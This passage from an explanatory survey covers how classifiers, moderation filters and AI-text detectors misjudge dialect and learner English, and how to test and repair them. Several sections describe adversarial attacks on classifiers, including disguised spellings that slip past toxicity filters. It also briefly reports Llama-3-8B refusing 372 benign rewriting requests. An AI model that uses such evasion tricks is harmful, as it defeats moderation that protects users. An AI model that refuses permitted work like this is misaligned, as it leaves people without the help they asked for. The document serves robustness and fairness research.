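| Learner's version wrong | 50 | 70 |

The classifier's accuracy is 91% on the corrected versions and 88% on the learners' versions. This loss of three percentage points understates how sensitive the classifier is, because it labeled only one version correctly in 70 pairs (7%). That was the corrected version in 50 pairs and the learner's version in 20. McNemar's test uses only those 70 pairs to check whether the loss could be due to chance. If errors and corrections were equally likely to mislead the classifier, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

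NUCLE's essays have no sentiment labels, so testing a review classifier would require collecting reviews by learners, having readers label them and paying someone to correct them. The corrector should change only the errors. The corrected reviews will still keep much of the learners' phrasing, as the experiments on native-language classifiers showed, so comparing the classifier's results on the two versions measures the effect of the errors, not of everything distinctive about learner English.

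Dialect writing has no errors to correct, so a speaker of both varieties can instead write a standard version of each review. Another speaker of both can check that the two versions express the same opinion.

### Grammar, vocabulary or an association with one label?

A classifier may misclassify a dialect text because of its grammar, its words or both. To separate the two effects, Ziems and colleagues made two synthetic African American English versions of each text in *VALUE*. On film reviews, dialect grammar alone lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.4 points, and adding the vocabulary lowered it by another 0.8.

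A third version with only the vocabulary changed would complete the comparison. Suppose changing the grammar alone lowers the classifier's score by one point, changing the vocabulary alone also lowers it by one point, and changing both lowers it by five. The classifier can then handle either change by using the rest of the sentence but does much worse when both occur together, which testing each change separately would not show.

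A classifier may also treat a style as evidence for a label. If non-standard grammar only makes a review harder to interpret, positive and negative reviews should be mislabelled about equally often. Suppose the 900 correctly labelled reviews are half positive and half negative, and that 38 of the 45 random failures change a positive review to negative. The failure rate is 8.4% for positive reviews and 1.6% for negative ones, which suggests that the classifier associates the changes with negative reviews.

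Two more checks can test that explanation. The tester can write sentences that express no opinion, such as "The film don't start until nine", and compare the probability of "negative" that the classifier gives each one with the probability it gives the standard version. The tester can also count how often each feature appears in positive and negative training reviews. If "don't" with a singular subject occurs mostly in negative reviews, the classifier may have learned to associate the two. As in the dialect tests, a paraphrase in standard English serves as a control.

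### How a tokeniser splits unfamiliar words

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while rare words and unusual spellings stay split into several.

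A tokeniser may keep "doing" as one token but may split "doin" into "do" and "in" (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025, *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*). The model then has to learn that these two pieces together mean the same as "doing", although "in" usually has a different role. Punctuation can cause similar splits. In one comparison, a tokeniser that separated words only at spaces kept "y'all" whole, but one with GPT-2's rules split it into "y", an apostrophe and "all".

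To measure the effect, Wegmann and colleagues trained a separate BERT model with each of several tokenisers. They tested the models on four tasks, including film-review sentiment, using the original texts, versions with misspellings, and versions that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in one of five dialects. The table gives the average scores for five vocabulary sizes.

| Tokens in vocabulary | Original | Misspelled | Dialect | Loss from misspellings | Loss from dialect |
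|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 14.0 | 1.8 |

The harm from misspellings depended heavily on vocabulary size. With only 500 tokens, nearly every word is split into small pieces, so a wrong letter changes less of the input. The loss from dialect stayed at about two points for every vocabulary size, probably because Multi-VALUE mostly rearranges, adds or removes ordinary words. For example, "The film don't have no dull scene" contains no unusual spellings for a tokeniser to split.

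Tokenisation is therefore a plausible cause of failures on misspellings and dialect spellings, but these results give little evidence that it causes failures on dialect grammar. The two-point loss may underestimate the effect of real dialect writing, which often includes spellings such as "doin". *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), whose data include Bavarian German, found that synthetic changes can broadly reproduce the way tokenisers split real dialect text. Someone testing a model on English could add spellings from real dialect writing to the grammar rules and measure the difference.

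The rules for dividing text before merging starts had the largest effect. A model whose tokeniser had no such rules scored 73.4 on the original texts and lost 3.6 points on dialect. The models tested had only 110 million parameters, and larger ones may have been trained on enough non-standard spellings to learn what the pieces mean.

The best tokeniser also depended on the task. When the models identified the types of error in NUCLE sentences, the F1 score was 14.1 with a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 23.6 with one of 64,000. A larger vocabulary can give a variant its own token, which helps a model tell it apart from the standard form. A tokeniser chosen to make a review classifier ignore misspellings may therefore be a poor choice for a program that has to detect them.

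To check whether word splitting causes a particular classifier's failures, a tester can count the tokens in each text before and after a change, then compare the failure rate for changes that split a word into more tokens with the rate for changes that don't. Replacing "walks" with "walk", for example, usually swaps one common token for another. If changes like this cause failures as often as changes that split words, splitting is not the main cause.

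### Does a worst-case rate predict performance on real writing?

If a search could try every version of a text that the rules allow and found no failure, no real variation within those rules would cause one. A very low failure rate from a thorough search is therefore reassuring, but only about the changes the rules include.

A high rate is much less informative, because a search ignores how often people write each pattern. Suppose a rare error appears in one learner review in 500 and a missing article appears in half of them, but a search can insert either one in any review. Two classifiers fail on these errors as follows:

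| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the rare error | 50% | 5% |
| Failure rate on the missing article | 1% | 6% |
| Worst-case rate | At least 50% | At most 11% |
| Expected failures on real reviews | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Classifier A looks far worse under attack but makes about a fifth as many errors on real reviews (0.5 ÷ 500 + 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.6%).

No published study seems to have measured both a worst-case rate and the same classifiers' performance on real dialect or learner text. The closest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who compared search attacks with random errors inserted in the proportions learners make them, though such text is still not real learner writing. On MRPC, the four models ranked in the same order under random errors and the genetic algorithm. On film reviews, the genetic algorithm's success rates were nearly equal across models, while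 the rates for random errors ranged from 3.5% to 5.8%. The genetic algorithm's results therefore don't show a difference that could matter to ordinary writers, although each random-error rate is based on only a few dozen failures.

*Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.28 between models' accuracy and their robustness to attack. This does not suggest that models that do well on ordinary text will also withstand attacks. However, the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance, given only 11 models and three attacks. The texts also did not specifically test dialect or learner English.

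Another weakness of synthetic tests, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, is that generated sentences may not resemble what speakers of African American English write. Even the human-checked film reviews in *VALUE* were mostly synthetic. Of the 592 reviews, 404 were program output that speakers had approved, and speakers had rewritten the other 188.

Synthetic dialect can also contain too few features. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026), a study of Korean dialects, took rules from spoken conversation and applied them to written sentences, which had places to apply them at only 22% to 62% of the rate in real dialect. In a small trial, asking the language model to generate colloquial sentences raised the figure from 39% to about 80%. But even when every rule was applied at every opportunity, the text was less strongly dialectal than real speech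 because the list of features was too short. English tests based on eWAVE, which also draws largely on speech, could have the same problem.

Finding out whether worst-case rates predict real performance would require running both tests on perhaps a dozen or more classifiers, using reviews by learners or dialect speakers paired with standard versions. A tester with only one classifier can still use the search to find failures and the paired reviews to estimate how often they occur. With 1,000 pairs, an estimated failure rate of 5% would be uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way.

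## How moderation filters and AI-text detectors treat non-standard English

A moderation filter's mistake can remove someone's post, and an AI-text detector's mistake can lead a school to accuse a student of cheating, whereas a mislabeled film review does its writer little harm. Anyone testing these filters and detectors has to check whether their errors are false positives or false negatives. If a filter already flags too many harmless posts in a dialect, a hostile writer gains nothing by imitating that dialect, but its ordinary speakers lose posts that broke no rule.

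### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless comment that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful comment that it lets through.

| | Filter flags the comment | Filter lets the comment through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comment | Correct | False negative |
| Harmless comment | False positive | Correct |

Each rate covers only one row of the table:

false-positive rate = harmless comments flagged ÷ all harmless comments

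false-negative rate = harmful comments let through ÷ all harmful comments

A false positive from an AI-text detector is a person's writing wrongly labeled as machine-written, and a false negative is machine-written text that the detector labels as human.

Most filters give each text a score, usually from 0 to 1, and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful comments but also flags more harmless ones. If a dialect feature raises the score of every comment that contains it, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold only for people who write that way.

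Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful comments, each in a standard and a dialect version with the same content (the results are invented):

| | Standard version | Dialect version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Harmful comments let through | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) |

A tester who counted only the harmful comments that got through would conclude that the filter works better on dialect. StyleAdv's 51.3% success rate against BERT on hate speech doesn't separate missed hate speech from harmless text wrongly flagged.

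### Biased labels in the training data

Researchers documented false positives on African American English in 2019. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect were correlated with toxic labels in widely used collections of tweets. Models trained on those collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it was in African American English or if its author identified as African American. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found a bias against African American English in all five, so a single faulty dataset can't explain it.

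Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. In a later study, from 2022, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on labels from such annotators can learn to flag harmless posts by Black users and miss abuse aimed at them.

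Biased labels also make the problem hard to measure. If the annotators of a test set wrongly marked a harmless dialect tweet as offensive, a filter that flags the tweet is scored as correct. A tester therefore needs labels from people who know the dialect.

### Grammar or swear words?

The 2019 findings don't show which part of the dialect triggers the filters. Harris, Halevy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022). They trained two BERT classifiers on different collections of labelled tweets and applied both to 50,000 tweets that a dialect model had identified as African American English. The first classifier labelled 28.5% of them offensive and 0.9% hateful, and the second labelled 19.9% abusive and 5.4% hateful.

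The researchers then took about 6,000 tweets that contained swear words and replaced those words with milder ones.

| Classifier | Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hateful | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| First | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Second | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Second | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |

With the two harmful labels combined, the first classifier flagged 98.6% of the original tweets and 66.0% of the reworded ones, and the second flagged 95.7% and 56.5%. Swear words clearly account for much of the flagging. But both classifiers still flagged the reworded tweets more than twice as often as the 50,000 tweets overall. One reason may be that the rewording was imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning.

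Some replacements also made the tweet milder, such as one that changed a sexist insult to "people", so a milder label may be correct for those tweets. The first classifier gave a harsher label to 166 of the reworded tweets (roughly 3%), and the second to 362 (roughly 6%).

Whether the original labels were mistakes depends on what the labels mean. In the first collection, offensive language meant any text with profanity or other offensive terms, whether or not it harms anyone. By that definition, the classifier was right to label most of the original tweets offensive. The harm comes when an operator removes everything with that label, because some words that count as profanity elsewhere are ordinary or friendly among speakers of the dialect.

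To study grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for phrases typical of four groups of dialect features.

| Tweets | Number | Offensive (first classifier) | Abusive (second classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Auxiliary verbs ("we was", "finna") | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspect markers ("he be", "I been") | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Markers before the verb ("ain't", "he done") | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
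| Sentence structure ("he don't", "don't never") | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |

The rates barely differ, and Harris and colleagues conclude that these features have little effect. But every row of the table consists of African American English, so it compares tweets with "he be" only to other tweets in the dialect, most of which probably contain dialect features too. If the grammar raised the scores of all these tweets equally, the table would look the same. Harris and colleagues call for a direct comparison with standard English, and rules like those in Multi-VALUE could produce the necessary pairs. The last group is also too small to support a conclusion.

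### A benchmark of toxic-bert

A more recent test has a similar problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used public model trained on comments that Google's Jigsaw unit collected for a competition. He compared the model's average scores on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, all from the same collection Harris and colleagues used.

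| Score | African American English | Standard American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.031 | 0.008 | 3.6 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

(Ghimire gives the ratios for toxicity and identity hate as 1.8 and 8.8.)

With 20,000 tweets, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tweets are not matched in content. A dialect model sorted them, and one of the tweets it placed in the African American group reads only "Smh", an abbreviation of "shaking my head" with no dialect grammar. If the two groups differ in how much swearing they contain, the findings of Harris and colleagues suggest that this alone would produce part of the gap. Ghimire writes that the model penalises people for "saying the exact same thing in a different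 dialect", but his benchmark doesn't compare tweets that say the same thing.

Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, though he acknowledges that some may have been toxic. His "false-positive rate" is therefore the share of tweets that the model flags. That share was higher for tweets in African American English at every threshold between the lowest and the highest.

The median toxicity score for African American English was about 0.05, far below the average of 0.279, so most of the tweets scored low and a minority scored very high. The number of posts a filter removes depends on its threshold, so a ratio of 1.9 between averages doesn't mean that it would remove 1.9 times as many posts.

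Ghimire also built an interactive tool that includes matched pairs, such as "I am not bothering anyone" and "I ain't bothering nobody". The paper gives scores for a pair about religion but none for the dialect pairs. A sentence about a man pointing a gun scored 0.68 when it called him Christian and 0.90 when it called him Muslim, so a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second. Scores for a few hundred matched dialect pairs would be better evidence than the 20,000 unmatched tweets.

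The benchmark covers a single model, whose own documentation recommends a successor that Ghimire did not test.

### Dialect and stated identity in large language models

Operators increasingly use large language models as moderation filters. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models change their hate-speech labels when a text reveals something about its writer. They conclude that dialect changes labels more often than a stated identity does, and that larger models are more robust.

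The figures below come from the 2024 version of the paper by Malik, Ng and colleagues, which compares four models. The 2025 version covers three large language models and one other language model, so its figures may differ. The researchers took 3,000 sentences from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, 600 of them hateful, and made two variants of each sentence for each of five groups: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean. One variant stated the speaker's identity, as in "The Indian person said, ...". For the other, Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in the group's dialect. The table shows how often each model's label changed, from the least to the most affected group.

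| Model | Accuracy on originals | Changed by stated identity | Changed by dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 12.4% to 24.0% | 12.1% to 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96% | 3.0% to 3.7% | 8.9% to 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82% | 9.5% to 13.3% | 20.0% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 99% | 1.8% to 2.3% | 7.7% to 10.7% |

Dialect had a larger effect than stated identity on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama-3-8B, stated identity changed more labels for every group except the Singaporean one.

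Larger models do better mainly when the speaker's identity is stated. For African American speakers, stating the identity changed 24.0% of the labels from Llama-3-8B and 3.7% of those from the larger Llama-3-70B. With the dialect version, the rates were 14.4% and 10.1%, respectively. For British English, both models' rates were about 12.6%.

These rates also count wrong labels that became right, so they are not attack success rates. GPT-3.5-turbo mislabelled 18% of the original sentences, so corrections could account for many of its changes. GPT-4-turbo mislabelled only about 1%, so nearly all its changes would be new errors if the rewriting had preserved the correct labels.

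But the pairs often differ in content. "I would put it back in after the procedure" became an African American English version that also said the speaker had no time for "no mess", and the classifier, in this case Llama-3-8B, labelled it hateful. A threat to shoot some children became a British English version suggesting that "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" would sort them out, and the classifier labelled it not hateful. These examples from the researchers' own paper suggest that the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning, although the researchers checked random samples and found that it did not.

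In another 372 of the 15,000 dialect versions, Llama-3-8B wrote a refusal instead of rewriting the sentence. If most of these refusals replaced hateful sentences, they would make up about 12% of the dialect versions of hateful sentences. Because a refusal contains nothing hateful, each one left in the data could count as a changed label.

The British results also raise doubts about whether bias against stigmatised dialects is the cause. Such a bias should affect African American English more than British English, but GPT-4-turbo changed 10.5% of its labels for the British versions and 8.5% for the African American ones. The study didn't use standard-English paraphrases as a control, so it can't rule out that any heavy rewording has a similar effect.

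The direction of the changes is also unclear. The introduction to the 2024 version says that labels changed more often for sentences originally judged not hateful. The results section says that GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B usually kept the label "not hateful", and that most models changed "hateful" to "not hateful". It also says that African American and Jamaican versions of sentences judged not hateful were more likely than the others to become "hateful". To tell whether such a model would silence dialect speakers or miss abuse, a platform would need its false-positive and false-negative rates for each dialect.

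The safety filters of language models have also proved sensitive to the style of a request, as *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports.

### Disguised spellings

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set of real online spellings to study how filters handle disguised words. They took toxic comments from a Jigsaw collection and used a BERT model to find the word that most affected each comment's score. A program then replaced that word with a variant found on social media, such as "stuppppid" for "stupid". Five paid workers judged whether each variant could plausibly replace the original word, and the researchers kept 1,339 sentences.

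The sentences are artificial because a program chose which word to change and which real spelling to use. The test falls between average-case and worst-case, since the program picked an important word in each sentence but changed only that one and didn't search for the most harmful spelling.

Every sentence in the test is toxic, so it measures only false negatives. The same is true of TaeBench. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective, Jigsaw's moderation service, missed 18.6% of the sentences with normal spelling and 32.8% of those with altered spelling.

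Perspective was the most robust of the systems tested, although it was the least accurate on normal spelling. A RoBERTa model was the most accurate on normal spelling, at 91.5%. On altered spelling, no system except Perspective scored higher than BERT's 55.7%. The best of four spelling correctors restored the original word in 75.5% of the sentences.

Results against a commercial service can go out of date quickly. Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered sentences from other researchers' published attacks on Perspective. The sentences had reported toxicity scores between 0.07 and 0.27, but in 2022 they scored between 0.55 and 0.88, so the service would have flagged all four at a threshold of 0.5.

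Disguised spelling and dialect grammar may push a filter's toxicity score in opposite directions. If a writer changes the insult "You are stupid" to "You are stuppppid", a tokeniser will probably split the last word into pieces that rarely appeared in toxic training comments, so the score is likely to fall. The dialect version "You stupid" leaves the insulting word intact, and its grammar can raise the score if similar sentences were often labelled toxic in the training data. It is uncertain whether grammar alone raises scores in practice, because Harris and colleagues found a strong effect only for swear words.

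Lowering a filter's threshold to catch disguised insults would therefore also flag more harmless posts in dialect. People also use unusual spellings for reasons other than disguise. According to the instructions for the *NoisyHate* workers, people stretch words to attract attention and alter them to make jokes. Dialect writers use spellings such as "dat" to reflect how they speak.

### False accusations of machine writing

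AI-text detectors can put learners at a similar disadvantage. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American essays as machine-written.

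The detectors often disagreed. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89. A school that treated a single positive result as proof would have falsely accused almost every student, and one that required all seven to agree would still have falsely accused about one in five.

A positive result from a detector is much weaker evidence of cheating when the writer is a learner. Suppose a teacher receives 100 essays, 10 of them machine-written, and a detector catches all 10. At the false-positive rate for learners, 61.2%, it also flags about 55 of the 90 honest students, so only 15% of the flagged students cheated. If the rate were 5.2%, it would flag about five honest students, and 68% of the flagged students would have cheated.

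The two groups of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, and the American ones from a dataset for research on automatic marking. The essays probably also differed in topic, and the writers in age and preparation. TOEFL candidates may also rely on memorised phrases. Liang and colleagues call their study a pilot with small samples. They add that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and that newer detectors might behave differently.

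### Why predictable wording can look machine-made

Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how well a language model can predict a text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Here are three short sentences with invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
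|---|---|---|
| "The film was good" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 5.6 |
| "The film was luminous" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.0001 | 31.6 |
| "The film were good" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.001, 0.1 | 26.6 |

A language model chooses words to which it gives a high probability, so its text tends to have low perplexity. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured perplexity with a Llama model. Human texts averaged 9.1, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT and 5.0 for GPT-4. But MPT-30B, an open-source model, averaged 14.0, so machine writing doesn't always have low perplexity.

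People with a small English vocabulary tend to choose common words, such as "good" where a more fluent writer might put "luminous". This makes their text more predictable, and a perplexity-based detector may mistake it for machine writing. In support of this explanation, Liang and colleagues found that the 18 TOEFL essays flagged by every detector had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

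They also tested the explanation by changing the vocabulary. When ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average false-positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The TOEFL result is the stronger evidence. ChatGPT had partly rewritten both the American and the TOEFL essays, so a detector that flagged the American essays was not entirely wrong. But the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the rewriting than before. A less predictable vocabulary can explain that drop, whereas machine involvement can't.

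Liang and colleagues found a similar difference among professional writers. They measured the perplexity of the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after the researchers accounted for review scores. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.033), and the country where someone works only roughly indicates their first language.

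### Learner errors in machine-written text

The last sentence in the table, "The film were good", complicates this explanation. A grammatical error is unexpected, so it raises perplexity and should make a text look more human. The RAID benchmark by Dugan and colleagues provides evidence for this. It contains texts by 11 language models in eight genres, including film reviews and news, and 11 kinds of altered text. Two of the alterations resemble learner errors. One inserts common misspellings, and the other deletes half of the articles ("a", "an" and "the").

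For each detector, the researchers chose thresholds that wrongly flagged about 5% of the human texts, then measured the share of machine-written texts that it caught. These are the results for six of the 12 detectors:

| Detector | Unaltered | Misspellings | Missing articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (trained on GPT-2 text) | 56.7% | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 59.8% | 52.1% |
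| Binoculars | 79.6% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 65.1% | 61.0% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 78.6% | 71.4% |

On average, misspellings lowered the share caught by about 5 percentage points, and missing articles lowered it by about 10. Missing articles had a larger effect on every detector in the table, but they may not be the more confusing error, because the program removed half of all articles and misspelled only a fifth of the words for which it had a common misspelling.

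Perplexity can't be the whole explanation either, because the RoBERTa detector, which doesn't measure it, lost the most. That detector learned to recognise GPT-2's output from examples. GPT-2 seldom leaves out articles, so text without them probably didn't resemble any of the machine-written text the detector was trained on. RADAR lost only 3 points, possibly because its developers trained it against a program that rewrote texts to fool it.

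The errors in RAID are false negatives, while those in the TOEFL experiment are false positives. A real learner's essay combines plain vocabulary, which makes it look machine-written, with grammatical errors, which make it look human. The vocabulary apparently had more effect in the TOEFL essays. This may not hold for beginners, who make more errors.

Inserting learner errors into fluent essays is a poor way to test how a detector treats learners. The errors would make the essays look more human, so the tester would wrongly conclude that learners are less likely than other writers to be falsely accused. Only real learner essays include the plain wording that seems to have caused the false accusations.

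### Choosing a threshold for learners

Dugan and colleagues say their results support the finding of bias against non-native writers. The benchmark is only indirect evidence of that bias, because its human texts come from sources such as BBC News, Wikipedia, Reddit and IMDb, and it doesn't identify which writers were learners. It does show that false-positive rates depend heavily on the threshold and the kind of text. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero flagged almost none of the human texts, RADAR flagged 3.5%, and GLTR flagged 99.3%.

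Genre matters just as much. To keep RADAR's false-positive rate at 5%, the researchers had to set its threshold at 0.016 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews. Any single threshold would produce very different false-positive rates for the two genres, and learners could be at a similar disadvantage. If a tenth of all writers are learners, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of fluent writers and 32% of learners still has an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

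*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) still uses RAID. It compares seven detectors on 12,871 of RAID's human texts, each with one machine-written counterpart and 11 altered versions of that counterpart, and sets the overall false-positive rate at 5%. RAID's machine-written texts come from models released by 2023, so these results can't show how well detectors recognise the output of current models. They also can't show whether false accusations against learners have become less common since the TOEFL experiment.

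RAID could help answer part of that question. Its published total of 6,287,820 texts is exactly 12 times the number of unaltered human and machine-written texts combined, which implies that the dataset also contains altered versions of the human texts. A tester could use these to measure how missing articles and misspellings affect the false-positive rate.

To measure the risk to learners directly, a tester needs essays that learners certainly wrote themselves, for example under supervision or before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The tester can set the detector's threshold on one set of these essays, check the false-positive rate on another, and see how many machine-written texts the detector still catches. With 91 essays, a false-positive rate of 5% would be uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way. Reducing that to two points would require about 450 essays.

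Liang and colleagues caution against using AI-text detectors in education, particularly with non-native speakers, and Dugan and colleagues oppose using them as grounds for any punishment.

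## Making a classifier robust to non-standard English

Retraining is usually the first repair to try, because the program used to attack the classifier can also produce training examples. A tester who can't retrain the classifier, perhaps because an outside company runs it, can instead rewrite each text before submitting it. Changing how the classifier represents words, or adding modules to it, takes more work.

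After any repair, the tester has to search for new adversarial examples against the repaired classifier, because the old ones target the old classifier's weaknesses. A repair can also lower accuracy on standard English, so the tester needs to measure that accuracy too.

### Fine-tuning on altered texts

Adversarial fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on altered texts with their correct labels. Running Morpheus on a whole training set would take too long, so Tan and colleagues used a shortcut:

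1. They collected the altered questions that had lowered a model's score and counted how often each kind of word ending appeared in them.
2. For each training text, a program gave the nouns, verbs and adjectives random endings, in proportion to those counts and without changing the part of speech.
3. The program did this four times per text, and the researchers trained the model on the original and its four variants.

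Suppose "-ing" verbs make up 25% of the counted endings, verbs ending in "-s" 15% and past-tense verbs 10%. If those are the only options for "bring", the program writes "bringing" 50% of the time, "brings" 30% and "brought" 20%.

The table shows F1 scores for SpanBERT, a question-answering model, before and after this training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Questions | Training | Standard text | Old Morpheus examples | New Morpheus search |
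|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an answer | None | 88.52 | 69.47 | – |
| | One epoch | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| | Four epochs | 86.15 | 84.93 | 82.92 |
| All | None | 87.71 | 73.26 | – |
| | One epoch | 86.00 | 84.72 | 82.41 |
| | Four epochs | 87.08 | 85.93 | 84.71 |

On answerable questions, the Morpheus attack lowered the original model's score by 19 points. After one epoch of retraining, a new search for adversarial examples lowered the model's score by only four points, though retraining also reduced its score on standard text by 1.7 points. The examples found against the original model lowered the retrained model's score by less than two points, so a tester who reused them would have overestimated the gain in robustness.

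Three more epochs raised the score on standard text for all questions but lowered it for those with an answer, so the gain must have come from questions whose correct reply is "no answer". Choosing endings without the weights had a similar effect, with a score on standard text of 87.12 for all questions but only 84.52 for those with an answer. After fine-tuning a classifier with a catch-all label, a tester should check that it hasn't simply started using that label more often.

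This training reduced performance on standard text more for translation. One epoch raised Transformer-big's BLEU score under a new attack from 20.57 to 31.43 but lowered its score on standard text from 43.16 to 39.84.

Tan and colleagues counted the endings in the same questions they used for the retest. The model learned only the proportions of the endings, so any advantage was probably small, but a tester can avoid the problem by counting endings in separate texts. To help learners, a tester could instead take the proportions from corrected essays and alter only as many words as learners usually get wrong.

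Yin and colleagues used the greedy search for learner errors to alter training texts from MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and retrained BERT on the original and altered texts together. With a small number of altered texts, accuracy on a corrupted test set rose from 46% to 82%, while accuracy on the original test set hardly changed. They did not report running a new search against the retrained model, so the 82% may overstate how well it would withstand one.

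Training on altered texts can also teach a classifier wrong labels, because some alterations change a text's true label. If a search turns "I could not fault the acting" into "I could fault the acting" and the tester keeps the label "positive", the classifier is trained to treat criticism as praise. Training examples therefore need the same checks on meaning and label as test results.

### Correcting or rewriting the text first

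Another approach is to correct the grammar of a text before the classifier receives it. A correction program could turn "The actors is wonderful" into "The actors are wonderful". Reviewers suggested this to Tan and colleagues, who agreed that it would probably help but objected to the extra computing. The correction program is often as large as the classifier, so using both would roughly double the computing needed to label each text, whereas fine-tuning adds none. Tan and colleagues worry that organisations with little money would accept worse results for minority users rather than pay for the correction program.

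In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a program called ATINTER to undo attacks. It is based on T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They ran TextFooler, the synonym attack, on the training texts and taught ATINTER to restore the original from the final altered text and from every intermediate version. They also trained it to leave unaltered texts unchanged.

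The next table shows the share of correctly labelled film reviews on which BERT withstood each attack.

| Attack | BERT alone | BERT with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 13.4% | 22.9% |
| TextBugger (words and characters) | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 18.6% | 25.3% |
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | 33.9% | 34.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 92.4% to 92.0%, but most attacks still succeeded. ATINTER worked much better on news topics, where the share of texts withstanding TextFooler rose from 18.2% to 73.0%. Replacing the standard version of T5, which has 220 million parameters, with one of three billion raised the share of film reviews that withstood attack from 29.4% to 45.9%, averaged over the five attacks.

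In the same experiments, ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews to 88.4% and raised the share that withstood TextFooler to only 5.7%. Fine-tuning probably worked better against Morpheus partly because an English word usually has fewer than five forms but can have many more near-synonyms, so a few random variants cover more of the changes Morpheus can make.

One rewriter can protect several classifiers. When Gupta and colleagues put a version of ATINTER trained for BERT in front of RoBERTa, the share of film reviews that withstood TextFooler rose from 5.0% to 25.1%. But ATINTER took an average of 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

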